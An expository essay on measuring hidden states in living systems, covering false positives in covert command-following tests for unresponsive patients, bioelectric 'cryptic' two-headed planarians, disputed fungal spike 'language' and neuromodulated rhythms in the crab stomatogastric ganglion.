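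Some of these patients may understand speech but be unable to move. Researchers test for this with commands that require no movement, such as "imagine playing tennis", and look for a matching change in brain activity. This is in effect a behavioural test with the response measured in brain activity instead of movement. The patient still has to hear the command, understand it and follow it.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 353 adults at six centres. The centres used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, or electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp, and 122 patients had both. Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on at least one of these tests.

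The study also included 112 patients who could follow commands or speak at the bedside. Only 43 of them (38%) responded on the brain tests, so the tests missed the other 62%. Bodien and colleagues suggest several reasons. The brain tests demand minutes of sustained attention, whereas a patient can squeeze a hand in a moment. Injured patients also drift in and out of awareness, and the centres set strict thresholds to avoid false positives.

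Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, mentions a patient who failed an fMRI test of this kind and later recovered enough to report that she had understood the task and tried to do it. Because an aware patient can fail the test, *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2012) treats a missing response as a "null" result, not a negative one. Bedside examinations can also miss responses. In another study Hawkins describes, a patient diagnosed as vegetative responded in the scanner, and doctors then examined the patient more thoroughly and found signs of minimal consciousness they had overlooked.

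fMRI and EEG agreed on which patients were positive only slightly more often than expected by chance (κ = 0.02 to 0.04), although two good tests for the same state should mostly pick out the same patients. For example, if two unrelated tests each marked a quarter of patients as positive, they would agree on 62.5% of patients, and a κ of 0.03 would raise this only to 63.6%. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may have changed between the two tests, or that the tests measure different abilities. The results are even harder to interpret because the share of silent patients who responded ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another.

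False positives would also reduce agreement between the tests. Bodien and colleagues considered them unlikely, because a patient would have to produce the right pattern by chance for minutes at a time. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the analysis can distinguish a sustained response from the ordinary fluctuations of a resting brain.

### Positive results when nobody gave a command

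A sham control can test that assumption. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published EEG analyses from their descriptions and code. They applied each analysis and its timetable of commands to patients' routine clinical EEGs, as if somebody had spoken the commands during the recording. Every positive result was false because no commands had been given.

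Seven of the ten analyses had false-positive rates between 0% and 6.9%. The other three had rates of 13.8%, 22.2% and 23.3%. The researchers then locked all their rules before repeating the test on 730 new patients, and the results were similar. In recordings from people in a coma 24 hours after a cardiac arrest, the same three analyses gave positive results for between 11.5% and 27.3% of patients. One of the three gave a positive result for 29 of 83 comatose patients whose brain activity was heavily suppressed.

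Each of the three had a different fault. Under a rule that Guger and colleagues published in 2018, the patient attends to touches on one part of the body, and a computer guesses which part from the EEG. The computer makes ten guesses, each among eight possibilities, and three correct guesses are enough for a positive result. A computer guessing at random would get at least three right about 12% of the time, so the rule was too lenient. Repeating the test made it more lenient. Among 639 patients with seven runs each, 14.1% were positive on the first run, and 62.9% were positive on at least one of the seven. If the runs were independent and each had a 14.1% chance of a positive result, about 65% of patients would have at least one, so the increase is roughly what chance would produce.

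The second analysis is from *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (du Bois and colleagues, 2026), which reports significant accuracy in 73.8% of patients. Its rule for letting a patient start training with a brain-computer interface compares the highest accuracy during a long task period with the highest during a short rest period. The longer period offers more chances of a high value, so its maximum tends to be higher even when there is no real response to detect. The paper's own results may still be valid, because du Bois and colleagues also ran a separate check against chance. When Gorenshtein and colleagues required patients to pass that check as well, the false-call rate fell from 22.2% to 2.3%.

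The third analysis, which Goldfine and colleagues published in 2011, compares the strength of brain rhythms after a command with their strength at rest. Testing whether a difference is larger than chance would produce requires the *variance*, a measure of how much the result would vary from one recording to another. The analysis estimates this with a *jackknife*, which leaves out one piece of data at a time and measures how much the result changes. The pieces must be independent for this to work. Here they were not, because the analysis makes several estimates from each command period by weighting the same few seconds in different ways, then leaves out one estimate at a time. If the patient is drowsy during those seconds, all the estimates from that period shift together.

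Neighbouring estimates carry nearly the same information, so leaving out one barely changes the answer, and the jackknife makes the result look steadier than it is. Gorenshtein and colleagues left out whole command periods instead, and the typical variance was 3.9 times what it would be if the estimates were independent. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it was about twice as large. A difference that had seemed to be two standard errors from zero was therefore only about one away. Chance produces a difference at least that large about a third of the time, rather than about 5% of the time.

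The correction reduced the false-call rate from 22.9% to 0.8% in the new patients, and from 11.5% to 2.4% in the comatose ones. When stroke patients alternated between imagining a movement and resting, the correction lowered detection only slightly, from 98.4% of sessions to 93.4%. But when patients imagined moving either the left or the right hand, both versions of the analysis usually failed to distinguish the two. The corrected analysis may therefore detect that a patient is doing something in response to the command without showing that she is following it.

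These false-call rates apply to recordings without commands. A patient who hears commands but doesn't follow them may react to the sound, so her chance of a false positive could be different. The rates also depend on how a programmer reads the original publications. The team built a second version of the du Bois analysis from the published text alone. It marked 96.0% of a set of recordings as positive, while the first version marked 26.5%, and the agreement between the two was κ = 0.02. Anyone measuring a test's false-call rate therefore has to use the exact program that will produce the results.

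### What a positive result is worth

The effect on a single patient depends on how many silent patients can really respond. *Updates in Management of Acute Disorders of Consciousness After Traumatic Injury* (2026) gives a range of 15–25%. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool in disorders of consciousness* (2026) reports that the largest study with a third method, near-infrared light, found responses in 7 of 50 patients (14%). These estimates come from the kinds of tests whose accuracy is in question, so the 15% in the following example is only an illustration.

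Suppose 150 of 1,000 silent patients can respond, and a test detects 38% of them. Bodien and colleagues found this share among patients who responded at the bedside. The table compares the two false-call rates for the Goldfine analysis.

| Result for 1,000 patients | False-call rate of 22.9% | False-call rate of 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 57 | 57 |
| False positives | 195 | 7 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 23% | 89% |
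| Chance that a patient with no response on the test can in fact respond | 12% | 10% |

Fewer than a quarter of the positive results would be right with the original variance, compared with about nine in ten with the corrected one. The calculation combines figures from different studies and assumes that the correction doesn't change the detection rate. If the correction halved that rate to 19%, about 81% of positive results would still be right. The 38% detection rate may be too high for a single test, because some of Bodien and colleagues' patients had two chances to respond.

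In the first column, 25% of patients test positive, the same share that Bodien and colleagues found. The match is a coincidence, since their centres used several methods, including fMRI, and nobody has measured the false-call rate of that combination. But the example shows that we can't infer from a result of 25% how many of the positive patients are aware.

Separate evidence suggests that positive results are not all noise. Hawkins cites a study in which, a year later, patients with covert responses were more than four times as likely as other silent patients to be able to manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day. The EEG analysis in that study was one of the seven with low false-call rates. However, a better outcome doesn't prove that a patient was aware during the test, because a less damaged brain could both recover better and produce more of the patterns that the test detects.

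The last row of the table matters just as much to families. A silent patient has a 15% chance of being able to respond before the test, and still has a 10% or 12% chance after a test that finds nothing. Hawkins argues that doctors should therefore presume that silent patients are conscious, whatever the scan shows, because it is worse to neglect a conscious person than to comfort an unconscious one. That is a sensible rule for pain relief and for how people talk at the bedside, but it doesn't help an investigator decide whether a particular test works. She needs both the false-call rate and the detection rate for that.

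With an unfamiliar system, she can usually measure only the false-call rate. She can record from a patch of frog skin without stimulating it and count how often her analysis finds a response. To measure how often the analysis detects real responses, she would need patches that she already knew could respond, just as Bodien and colleagues had 112 patients who could follow commands. Until she has them, a positive result can count as evidence if her false-call rate is low, but she can't tell how much a negative result should lower her estimate.

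## Electrical signals: voltage patterns in tissue and disputed spikes

An investigator can measure the voltage across cell membranes in a patch of frog skin, even though the skin can't follow a command and is doing nothing. She can also change the voltage and see what the tissue builds. In one experiment on flatworms, a voltage-sensitive dye revealed a difference that had not shown up in anatomy or gene markers. But electrical recordings are easy to over-interpret, because an electrode in almost any damp material will pick up a fluctuating voltage.

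### Where the voltage comes from

Cells pump sodium out and potassium in, so potassium may be thirty times more concentrated inside a cell than outside it. Some of it leaks back out through *ion channels*, protein pores that let particular charged atoms (ions) through. Each potassium ion that leaves takes a positive charge with it, so the inside of the cell becomes negative. Eventually the electrical pull inwards balances the tendency to leak out. For an ion with one positive charge at room temperature, this happens at:

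V = 58 millivolts × log₁₀(concentration outside / concentration inside)

If potassium is thirty times more concentrated inside the cell than outside, V is about −86 millivolts. Real cells also leak other ions, such as sodium, so most settle at a less negative voltage. A cell is *depolarised* when its inside becomes less negative and *hyperpolarised* when it becomes more negative.

*Gap junctions*, the pores that join neighbouring cells, even out these voltages. Suppose two cells would sit at voltages E₁ and E₂ if they were separate. If g is how well each cell's own membrane conducts and G is how well the junction conducts, the difference between them after joining is:

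V₁ − V₂ = (E₁ − E₂) / (1 + 2G/g)

If the junction conducts ten times as well as the membrane, a difference of 40 millivolts shrinks to about 2. Blocking the junction restores the original difference. A drug that blocks gap junctions throughout a tissue therefore breaks large areas of similar voltage into smaller patches. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* points out that gap junctions carry small molecules as well as ions, so the drug blocks those too. An experiment with such a drug therefore can't show on its own that voltage was what mattered.

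### Tools for reading and writing

| Tool | Use | Speed | Resolution | Invasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode inside a cell | Reads and writes | Under a millisecond | One cell | Punctures the cell |
| Electrodes outside cells | Mostly reads | Milliseconds | Usually many cells added together | From none (on the skin) to a needle wound |
| Slow voltage-sensitive dye | Reads | Seconds to minutes | Small groups of cells near the surface | Subject soaks in dye and must keep still |
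| Drugs acting on channels or pumps | Writes | Minutes to hours | Usually the whole animal | May affect other processes |
| Added channel genes | Writes | Hours | Descendants of the injected cell | Injection into the embryo |
| Light-controlled channels or pumps | Writes | Milliseconds to seconds | Wherever the light falls | Needs an added gene and tissue that light can reach |

Electrodes can pick up the combined signals of many cells, and scalp recordings from patients are an extreme case. Researchers who want to follow many single neurons in a roundworm usually image calcium levels instead, which track voltage only indirectly.

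Dyes suit slow patterns spread over a whole body. DiBAC₄(3), the usual choice for flatworms, enters depolarised cells more readily, so they glow more brightly. Researchers can compare the glow between regions but can't read a voltage in millivolts from it, and pigment or thick tissue can also change it. In flatworms, the dye is visible only to a depth of about 50 micrometres, or a few layers of cells.

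The effect of opening a channel depends on the ions on either side of it. Chloride is negatively charged, so a cell that loses chloride becomes less negative inside. *Neurally Derived Tissues in Xenopus laevis Embryos Exhibit a Consistent Bioelectrical Left-Right Asymmetry* describes how researchers use this to depolarise chosen cells in frog embryos. They inject those cells with the genetic instructions for a chloride channel, then add ivermectin, a drug that opens it. In a solution with more chloride, the same channel could have the opposite effect. Researchers can't yet add channel genes to planarians, so they rely on drugs and on switching off the worms' own genes.

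### The hidden second head

When a planarian is cut into pieces, each piece normally regrows exactly what it is missing. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) cut the heads and tails off *Dugesia japonica* and put the trunks into octanol, which blocks gap junctions. After three days they moved the trunks to spring water, where octanol leaves the tissues within about a day, and let them regrow until day 21. Of 593 trunks, 25% grew a head at each end, 72% grew into normal-looking worms and about 3% grew into eyeless shapes.

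*Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms' regenerative body plan after injury* (Tufts University, 2017) reports that 23% of the normal-looking worms grew two heads when researchers cut them again in plain water. The researchers had first assumed that the drug had not affected these worms.

| Worms cut | Treatment after cutting | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol | 593 | 25% grew two heads |
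| Normal-looking, after octanol | Plain water | 155 | 23% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking, after octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking, after octanol | SCH-28080 (hyperpolarises cells) | 100 | 1% grew two heads |
| Two-headed | Plain water | 100 | All grew two heads |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 102 | 34% grew one head |

If the normal-looking worms had been unaffected, hardly any should have grown a second head in plain water. The 23% that did could mean either that about a quarter of the worms were certain to grow two heads or that every worm had about a one in four chance. In the first case, the affected worms would all grow two heads at the first cut, and the rest would stay one-headed when cut again. Durant and colleagues found instead that the one-headed worms kept producing the same mix of outcomes each time they were cut, which suggests that nearly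 all the normal-looking worms had changed.

The team then looked for differences between these worms, which they call *cryptic*, and normal ones. Three markers of mature head tissue appeared only at the head end, as did *ndk*, a gene that becomes active early in head formation. A tail gene was as active in the cryptic worms' tails as in normal tails. Stem cells also divided in the tail, whereas the region in front of a planarian's eyes has no dividing stem cells.

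The voltage dye did show a difference. In normal worms, the head end is depolarised relative to the tail, but cryptic worms had a second depolarised region at the tail (p = 0.025 compared with normal tails). Filming the worms, staining them for these genes or counting their stem cells would not have distinguished them from normal worms. Only measuring the voltage or cutting the worms again revealed the difference.

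The two kinds of evidence are not quite comparable, however. Staining for genes kills the worm, so nobody could know how many heads a stained worm would have grown. The researchers tested each mature-tissue marker on five cryptic worms. If only the 23% that were about to grow two heads had carried an abnormal marker, a sample of five would have included none of them 27% of the time. The voltage dye doesn't kill the worm, so the researchers could cut each one after imaging it. Their voltage comparison used only the worms that then grew two heads.

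That choice leaves it unclear whether the voltage predicts what an individual worm will do. If every cryptic worm has the same one in four chance of regrowing two heads, those that regrow one should also have depolarised tails. If their tails look normal, the voltage would predict the outcome, but it would be harder to explain why the mix of one-headed and two-headed worms stays the same from one round to the next. The comparison requires only images of the other cryptic worms, which existing techniques can produce.

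Durant and colleagues also tested the voltage's role by changing it. SCH-28080 blocks a pump in the cell membrane and hyperpolarises planarian tissue. Cryptic worms that regrew in the drug almost never produced a second head, and about a third of two-headed worms treated with it became one-headed. These worms remained one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting, while two-headed worms treated only with the drug's solvent stayed two-headed. Leftover drug is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts so long. But the drug reached every cell, so the experiment doesn't show that the voltage had to change in the depolarised tail in particular.

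### Making eyes in frog embryos

Researchers can run a more specific test in frog embryos by adding different channels that change the voltage in similar ways. If only one channel produced an effect, the channel protein itself might be responsible. *Mechanisms Underlying Influence of Bioelectricity in Development* reviews experiments in which several channels each made frog embryos grow extra eyes. The channels have little in common apart from their effect on voltage, so voltage is the simplest explanation. Levin's claim that gut and tail tissue can form eyes relies on this method.

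The same review describes experiments on the faces of frog embryos. Disrupting a potassium channel called Kir2.1 deforms the face. Researchers produced the same defects by shining light on embryos that carried either a light-controlled channel or a light-controlled pump, both of which should change the voltage in a similar way. They also disrupted a protein that swaps sodium for hydrogen, and the face developed normally. That swap shouldn't affect voltage because the two ions have the same charge, so the experiment works like a control for the general harm of disturbing ion transport.

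Accounts of the eye experiments differ on which way the voltage has to change. The review says that the added channels depolarise cells, and *Genome-wide analysis reveals conserved transcriptional responses downstream of resting potential change* also describes a depolarising channel that induces well-formed eyes. But *Precise control of ion channel and gap junction expression is required for patterning of the regenerating axolotl limb* attributes extra eyes to hyperpolarisation by a potassium channel, Kv1.5. Both could be right if a cell must reach a particular voltage range to become part of an eye, since some cells would start above it and others below. An investigator could check this by measuring the voltage each channel produces in the cells that go on to form the eye.

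Even then, the experiments would show that voltage can start eye development, not that it contains a plan for an eye. A frog cell already has the genes and signalling pathways to build one. *Pax6* and voltage, the two options considered earlier for influencing the tissue, are two ways of starting that development, and one may work in more places than the other.

### The chemical account of heads and tails

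Most planarian researchers explain the choice between head and tail through chemical signals. *Wnt* proteins pass between cells and make another protein, *beta-catenin*, build up in the cells that receive them. High beta-catenin leads to a tail and low beta-catenin to a head. In *egal-1 and microtubules promote regeneration polarity in planarians*, Miliard, Moreno and colleagues (2025) describe how this works at a wound. Cells switch on the gene *wnt1* at any wound, but switch on *notum*, which makes a Wnt inhibitor, mainly at wounds facing the missing head. The inhibitor keeps beta-catenin low there, and a head grows.

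Strong writing tests support this account. When researchers disable beta-catenin, planarians grow heads where tails should be, and even uninjured worms sprout heads around their edges. Some planarian species can't normally regrow a head from every part of the body, and *Evolutionary dynamics of whole-body regeneration across planarian flatworms* reports that blocking Wnt signalling corrected these defects.

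*A comparative analysis of planarian regeneration specificity* (Cleland, Vu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the Wnt system may also hold a hidden state. The study examined *Girardia sinensis*, a species whose thin slices often grow two heads. Beta-catenin levels rise from head to tail, so the two ends of a slice differ, but they differ less when the slice is thin or the worm is long. If the gradient were linear, a 1-millimetre slice would span a sixth of it in a 6-millimetre worm but only an eighteenth in an 18-millimetre one. None of the slices from the small worms grew two heads, compared with 40% of those from the large worms.

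The researchers then flattened the gradient before cutting. They kept 18-millimetre worms for seven days in a drug that blocks Wnt release, moved them to clean water for four days, and cut 2-millimetre slices, which normally regrow correctly. More than 15% of the slices grew two heads, including over half of those from the middle of the body. About 12% of the drug remained in worms of this size at cutting, but untreated slices given that remaining dose during regrowth grew two heads less often than the pre-treated slices. The assessment published with the paper describes the evidence for differences between species as convincing, but some of the results as over-interpreted.

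In this experiment, as in Durant's, something that happened before a cut changed how many heads grew after it. Cleland and colleagues found the difference in beta-catenin, which Durant's team did not measure. The tail gene that Durant's team checked codes for one Wnt receptor, and its activity could be normal even in a worm whose beta-catenin gradient was too flat. So the cryptic worms may have had an abnormal chemical pattern as well as an abnormal voltage pattern. However, the cryptic worms kept their hidden state for months, while the Wnt gradient in Cleland's worms began to recover during the four days in clean water.

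### Whether voltage instructs, permits or relays

A signal *instructs* a process if different values lead to different results. It *permits* the process if it only has to stay within some range, and it *relays* if it passes on an instruction from elsewhere. Levin told Tufts University that bioelectricity has a "powerful instructive role" in reprogramming anatomy.

*Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that depolarising cut planarians with ivermectin and chloride gives two-headed worms, while hyperpolarising them with SCH-28080 gives headless ones. These opposite effects are some evidence that voltage helps determine what regrows, since they would be unlikely if voltage only permitted regrowth. But the same review notes that drugs acting on serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine can also produce both two-headed and headless worms, so the result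 is not specific to voltage.

Durant and colleagues let ten trunks regrow in water for two days, long enough for tail genes to switch on at the rear wound, and then blocked gap junctions for three days. By day five, the tail marker had disappeared in three of the ten and weakened in another three. Blocking the junctions can therefore disturb a tail programme that has already begun. Durant (2018), in the thesis *The Biophysical Regulation of Target Morphology in the Planarian Flatworm*, argues that voltage signals at a wound precede and cause the first known difference in gene activity. The order of events is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it, and an earlier chemical difference may still be undiscovered.

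In an earlier experiment cited by Durant and colleagues, SCH-28080 suppressed extra heads even after researchers had disabled beta-catenin. If voltage affected heads only by changing beta-catenin, the drug should have made little difference. Voltage probably also acts at a later step or along a separate path, although disabling a gene in planarians often leaves some of its protein behind.

The gene *notum* does not determine the number of heads either. When Miliard and colleagues disabled a gene called *egal-1*, 13 of 15 worms switched on *notum* at wounds where a tail should grow, yet the worms still regrew normal heads and tails. Miliard and colleagues write that the core mechanism of the choice between head and tail "remains unresolved". Cleland and colleagues conclude that several cues work in parallel and that species rely on them to different degrees. Voltage could be one of these cues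 in *Dugesia japonica* without being the main one in every planarian.

Durant and colleagues' own model also gives voltage a more modest role than the word "instructive" suggests. In the model, a signal travels from head to tail and keeps the rear wound from growing a head. A depolarised tail blocks the signal, and head and tail programmes then compete, with a random outcome. On this account, the voltage pattern allows a second head to grow but doesn't specify one, which would explain why three-quarters of cryptic worms regrow only one head. Chis-Ciure and Levin's claim that the pattern specifies the number of heads is therefore stronger than this experiment supports, although the lasting effect of SCH-28080 is good evidence that voltage helps to determine the number.

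A better experiment would measure voltage and beta-catenin in the same groups of cryptic worms, then restore each to normal while holding the other at its abnormal value. If restoring the voltage prevented second heads while beta-catenin stayed abnormal, the electrical account would be much stronger.

Researchers outside Levin's laboratory have found related effects. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism for Ion Channel and Stem Cell Research* recounts how, in the 1940s and 1950s, Marsh and Beams controlled which end of a planarian fragment became the head by applying electrical signals. *Two-headed planaria*, a single-author preprint, reports replicating the lasting two-headed form with gap junction inhibitors. Neither result tests the main claim, that one-headed worms carry a hidden tendency to grow two heads and that their voltage reveals it. An independent laboratory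 should repeat that part of the work, and the people scoring the worms should not know which ones were treated with octanol.

The repeat would also need untreated worms from the same stock, because growing two heads is a fairly common mistake. Disabling a calcium channel can cause it, as can drugs that break up a cell's internal scaffolding. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel*, which disputes a claim about a two-headed worm that had been in orbit, cites a report of four two-headed worms in one untreated culture. Such cases are a reason to distrust a single two-headed worm, but they don't explain Durant's results well, because about a quarter of several hundred worms grew two heads.

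### Spikes in fungi

In *Language of fungi derived from their electrical spiking activity*, Adamatzky (2022) drew a more ambitious conclusion from a much weaker signal. He pushed pairs of needle electrodes, 1–2 centimetres apart, into four species of fungi or the material they were growing in, and recorded the voltage between each pair for one and a half to five days. Depending on the species, the spikes came 41 to 116 minutes apart on average, and their average height was 0.007 to 0.3 millivolts. A neuron's spike lasts about a millisecond and is roughly 100 millivolts high when measured from inside the cell.

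Adamatzky assumed that the fungi use spikes to communicate and grouped the spikes into "words". Two spikes belonged to the same word if the gap between them was shorter than a threshold. He tried two thresholds, the average gap and twice the average gap. With the shorter threshold, the words of *Cordyceps militaris* averaged 4.7 spikes, close to the 4.8 letters of an average English word.

Random spikes would also form words under this rule. If spikes occur independently at a steady average rate, the chance that a gap is longer than θ is e^(−θ/a), where e is about 2.718. A word ends at the first such gap, so its average length is:

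average word length = e^(θ/a)

| Source of spikes | Average word length, θ = a | Average word length, θ = 2a |
|---|---|---|
| *Cordyceps militaris* | 4.7 | 8.9 |
| *Flammulina velutipes* | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| *Schizophyllum commune* | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| *Omphalotus nidiformis* | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Random spikes | 2.7 | 7.4 |

With the longer threshold, random spikes give words about as long as the fungal ones. With the shorter threshold, the fungal words are somewhat longer, which means the spikes tend to come in bursts. Bursts are not evidence of language, and an electrode that occasionally slips would also produce them. The threshold can also be chosen freely, and setting it at 1.57 times the average gap would give random spikes the same average word length as English.

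In *Does electrical activity in fungi function as a language?* (2024), Michael Blatt, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum and colleagues argue that the fluctuations probably come from non-biological noise and recording faults, and that in any case they have none of the characteristics of language. Language Log's *Mushroom language?* quotes their comparison with Cleve Backster, a polygraph expert who put electrodes into yogurt in the 1970s. Backster detected swings of a few millivolts to several tens of millivolts and took them for communication between bacteria. Such swings, which are at least ten times as large as Adamatzky's average spikes, can come from small vibrations and slow movement of the electrode tip.

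Adamatzky's experiment therefore needed a recording from the same material without a living fungus in it, but his paper doesn't describe one. He also kept the fungi in the dark at a constant temperature and applied no stimulus, so the recordings can't show that the spikes depend on anything around the fungus. He cites earlier experiments in which fungi changed their electrical activity in response to touch, chemicals and light. Those experiments are better evidence that fungal voltage carries information, though a damaged or growing fungus might change its voltage without using the change as a signal.

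The closest thing to evidence that anything receives these spikes is that spikes in one fruiting body of *Schizophyllum commune* sometimes preceded spikes in its neighbour. The delay fell from about 24 minutes to less than a minute and a half during the recording, whereas messages travelling at a steady speed would arrive after roughly the same delay each time. The two fruiting bodies also grew on the same twig, so a change in its moisture could have affected both.

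Adamatzky himself has suggested a simpler explanation. In a Guardian interview that a reader quotes on Languagehat's *Do Fungi Talk?*, he says that the growing tips of a fungus are electrically charged and may produce a spike when they pass between the electrodes. In the same article, the biologist Dan Bebber notes that the spikes are similar in rhythm to the pulses in which fungi transport nutrients.

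More recent recordings include some of the missing controls. *Microelectrode array measurements of fungal mycelium reveal growth-associated electrical activity* compares a growing fungus with a sterile dish on the same kind of electrodes, photographs the growth around each electrode, and adds a fungicide. It links the electrical activity to growth, which makes a biological origin more likely but is equally consistent with communication and with Adamatzky's explanation about charged tips. According to *Propagation of electrical spike trains in substrates colonised by oyster fungi*, fungal signals differ fundamentally from those of neurons, and researchers generally attribute the fungal signals to ions moving during transport and metabolism. *Fungal Frontiers in (Bio)sensing* describes their function as unresolved.

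Playback would test communication more directly than any analysis of word lengths. A researcher could feed a recorded train of spikes into one side of a fungal colony, feed the same spikes into another colony with the gaps between them shuffled, then compare growth or enzyme release on the far side of each. Both colonies would receive the same amount of current, so a consistent difference between them would mean the fungus responds to the order of the gaps.

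## Chemical signals: modulators, gene expression and disputed memory molecules

An investigator recording voltage follows one quantity in each cell, but one studying chemistry has thousands of kinds of molecule to choose from, any of which could be a signal. Even the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, makes more than 300 *neuropeptides*, short chains of amino acids that neurons release as signals. If the investigator compared trained and untrained worms on 300 peptides unrelated to the training, she should expect about 15 false positives at the usual 5% significance threshold.

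Chemical signals can also pass between neurons that aren't wired together. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, a chemical crosses a gap to a particular receiving cell. A *neuromodulator* is a chemical that changes how neurons respond, often at a distance, and it can affect any cell it reaches that has the right receptor. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) maps the likely routes of monoamines, a family of neuromodulators that includes dopamine and serotonin. Only 18 of the worm's neurons release monoamines, but 251 have a receptor for at least one. About 96% of the resulting links have no matching synapse or gap junction, so anyone who traced only the wiring would miss nearly all of them. Monoamines also act more slowly than synapses, over seconds or longer rather than milliseconds, and a change in gene activity can last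 for days.

Methods that survey many chemicals at once usually destroy the sample. Sequencing a cell's RNA, the working copies it makes of its genes, shows which of tens of thousands of genes are active, but researchers have to break the cell open to extract the RNA. Mass spectrometry identifies molecules by their mass and uses up the sample, although researchers can take some blood from a crab without killing it. Fluorescent sensors, proteins that glow when they bind a particular molecule, can track changes in living cells within a second, but each sensor detects only the molecule it was designed for. An investigator who doesn't know which chemical matters therefore has to begin with measurements from single moments, and often can't observe what the animal does next.

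Writing involves a similar compromise. A drug added to the water is easy to use but reaches every cell. *Uncaging* is more precise. Researchers attach a light-sensitive group that keeps a molecule inactive, then release the molecule at a chosen spot with a flash of light. Gene silencing stops cells from making a particular protein, but it takes hours or days to work, and other genes may compensate in the meantime.

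### One circuit, several rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 neurons in the Jonah crab, drives the stomach muscles. It produces two main rhythms: the pyloric rhythm, which repeats about once a second and moves chewed food onwards, and the gastric mill rhythm, which repeats every 10 to 20 seconds and works the teeth inside the stomach. Of these neurons, 22 take part in one or both rhythms. The ganglion keeps working in a dish, where researchers can record from it and control the fluid around it.

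In *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*, Fickling, Cook and colleagues (2025) cut the ganglion's connections to the rest of the nervous system and bathed it in a neuropeptide called G-SIFamide. The peptide can start a chewing rhythm in which one neuron fires for more than a second at a time, instead of its usual quarter of a second, and interrupts the pyloric rhythm while it fires. Other modulators start chewing rhythms without these long bursts. The connections are the same in each case, so a wiring diagram can't show which rhythm the ganglion is producing.

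The peptide's effect also depended on what else was in the fluid. In plain saline, a low dose produced no chewing rhythm in 82% of the 200-second segments analysed. The same dose in blood from crabs that had eaten an hour earlier produced a regular chewing rhythm in 86% of segments. In blood from unfed crabs, the dose had an intermediate effect, similar to that of ten times as much peptide in saline. Blood without added peptide never started the rhythm. Testing the blood and the low dose separately would therefore have missed most of their combined effect.

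Mass spectrometry found none of the same peptide in blood from either fed or unfed crabs, so Fickling and colleagues suspect that other hormones, which they have not identified, cause the effect. Each ganglion supplied several segments, so the percentages make the experiment look larger than it was. But the effect also appears in the eight ganglia tested in both fluids, where the average number of long bursts rose from 19 in saline to 72 in blood from fed crabs.

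### What the rhythm leaves open

Circuits with very different settings can also produce nearly the same rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled the pyloric circuit as three neurons joined by seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, which made 135,000 combinations. The researchers paired each of these with 150 combinations of model neurons that had different mixes of ion channels, and simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

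In 4,047,375 of the circuits (20%), the neurons fired in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 of the circuits (2.2%), all 15 features fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' averages. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum tested if the other settings suited it, but the seventh was almost always weak.

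If all 20,250,000 circuits are equally likely, identifying one takes about 24.3 bits of information. Learning that its rhythm is normal supplies 5.5 bits and leaves 18.8. A more precise recording would help, but it still wouldn't identify the circuit. Prinz and colleagues chose one normal circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 circuits that matched it to within 10% on every feature. Choosing among those would take another 9.3 bits. The exact figures depend on how finely the researchers divided the settings, but the recording leaves most of the circuit's settings unknown. It does narrow down the pacemaker neuron, which largely sets the speed of the rhythm.

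The number of working models doesn't show how much real animals vary. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can show this. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that real circuits also have to work under many neuromodulators, which might rule out some of the combinations. But they also cite measurements from crustacean neurons showing that the density of a given ion channel differs severalfold between animals. Model circuits in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) also varied widely, with seven of 15 settings spanning more than 94% of their allowed range across circuits with the same firing order.

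Disturbing a circuit can reveal differences that its normal rhythm hides. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls such differences "cryptic", the word Durant's team used for normal-looking flatworms that might regrow two heads. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 models with similar rhythms but very different settings, then changed the settings at random. Some models tolerated much larger changes than others, but all of them tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their neurons' ion channels. That may be partly because the models had 27 ion-channel settings and only seven synaptic ones, so changing the ion channels altered more settings at once. But the result was similar when the researchers varied two settings at a time in two of the models.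 Many neuromodulators act on ion channels, so they are good candidates for this kind of test.

In 2021, Powell and colleagues compared two chewing rhythms in real crab tissue that look alike but arise from different mechanisms. Input from a sensory neuron affected both in the same way, but the hormone CCAP turned them into different rhythms. An investigator who had tried only the sensory neuron might have concluded that the two rhythms shared a mechanism.

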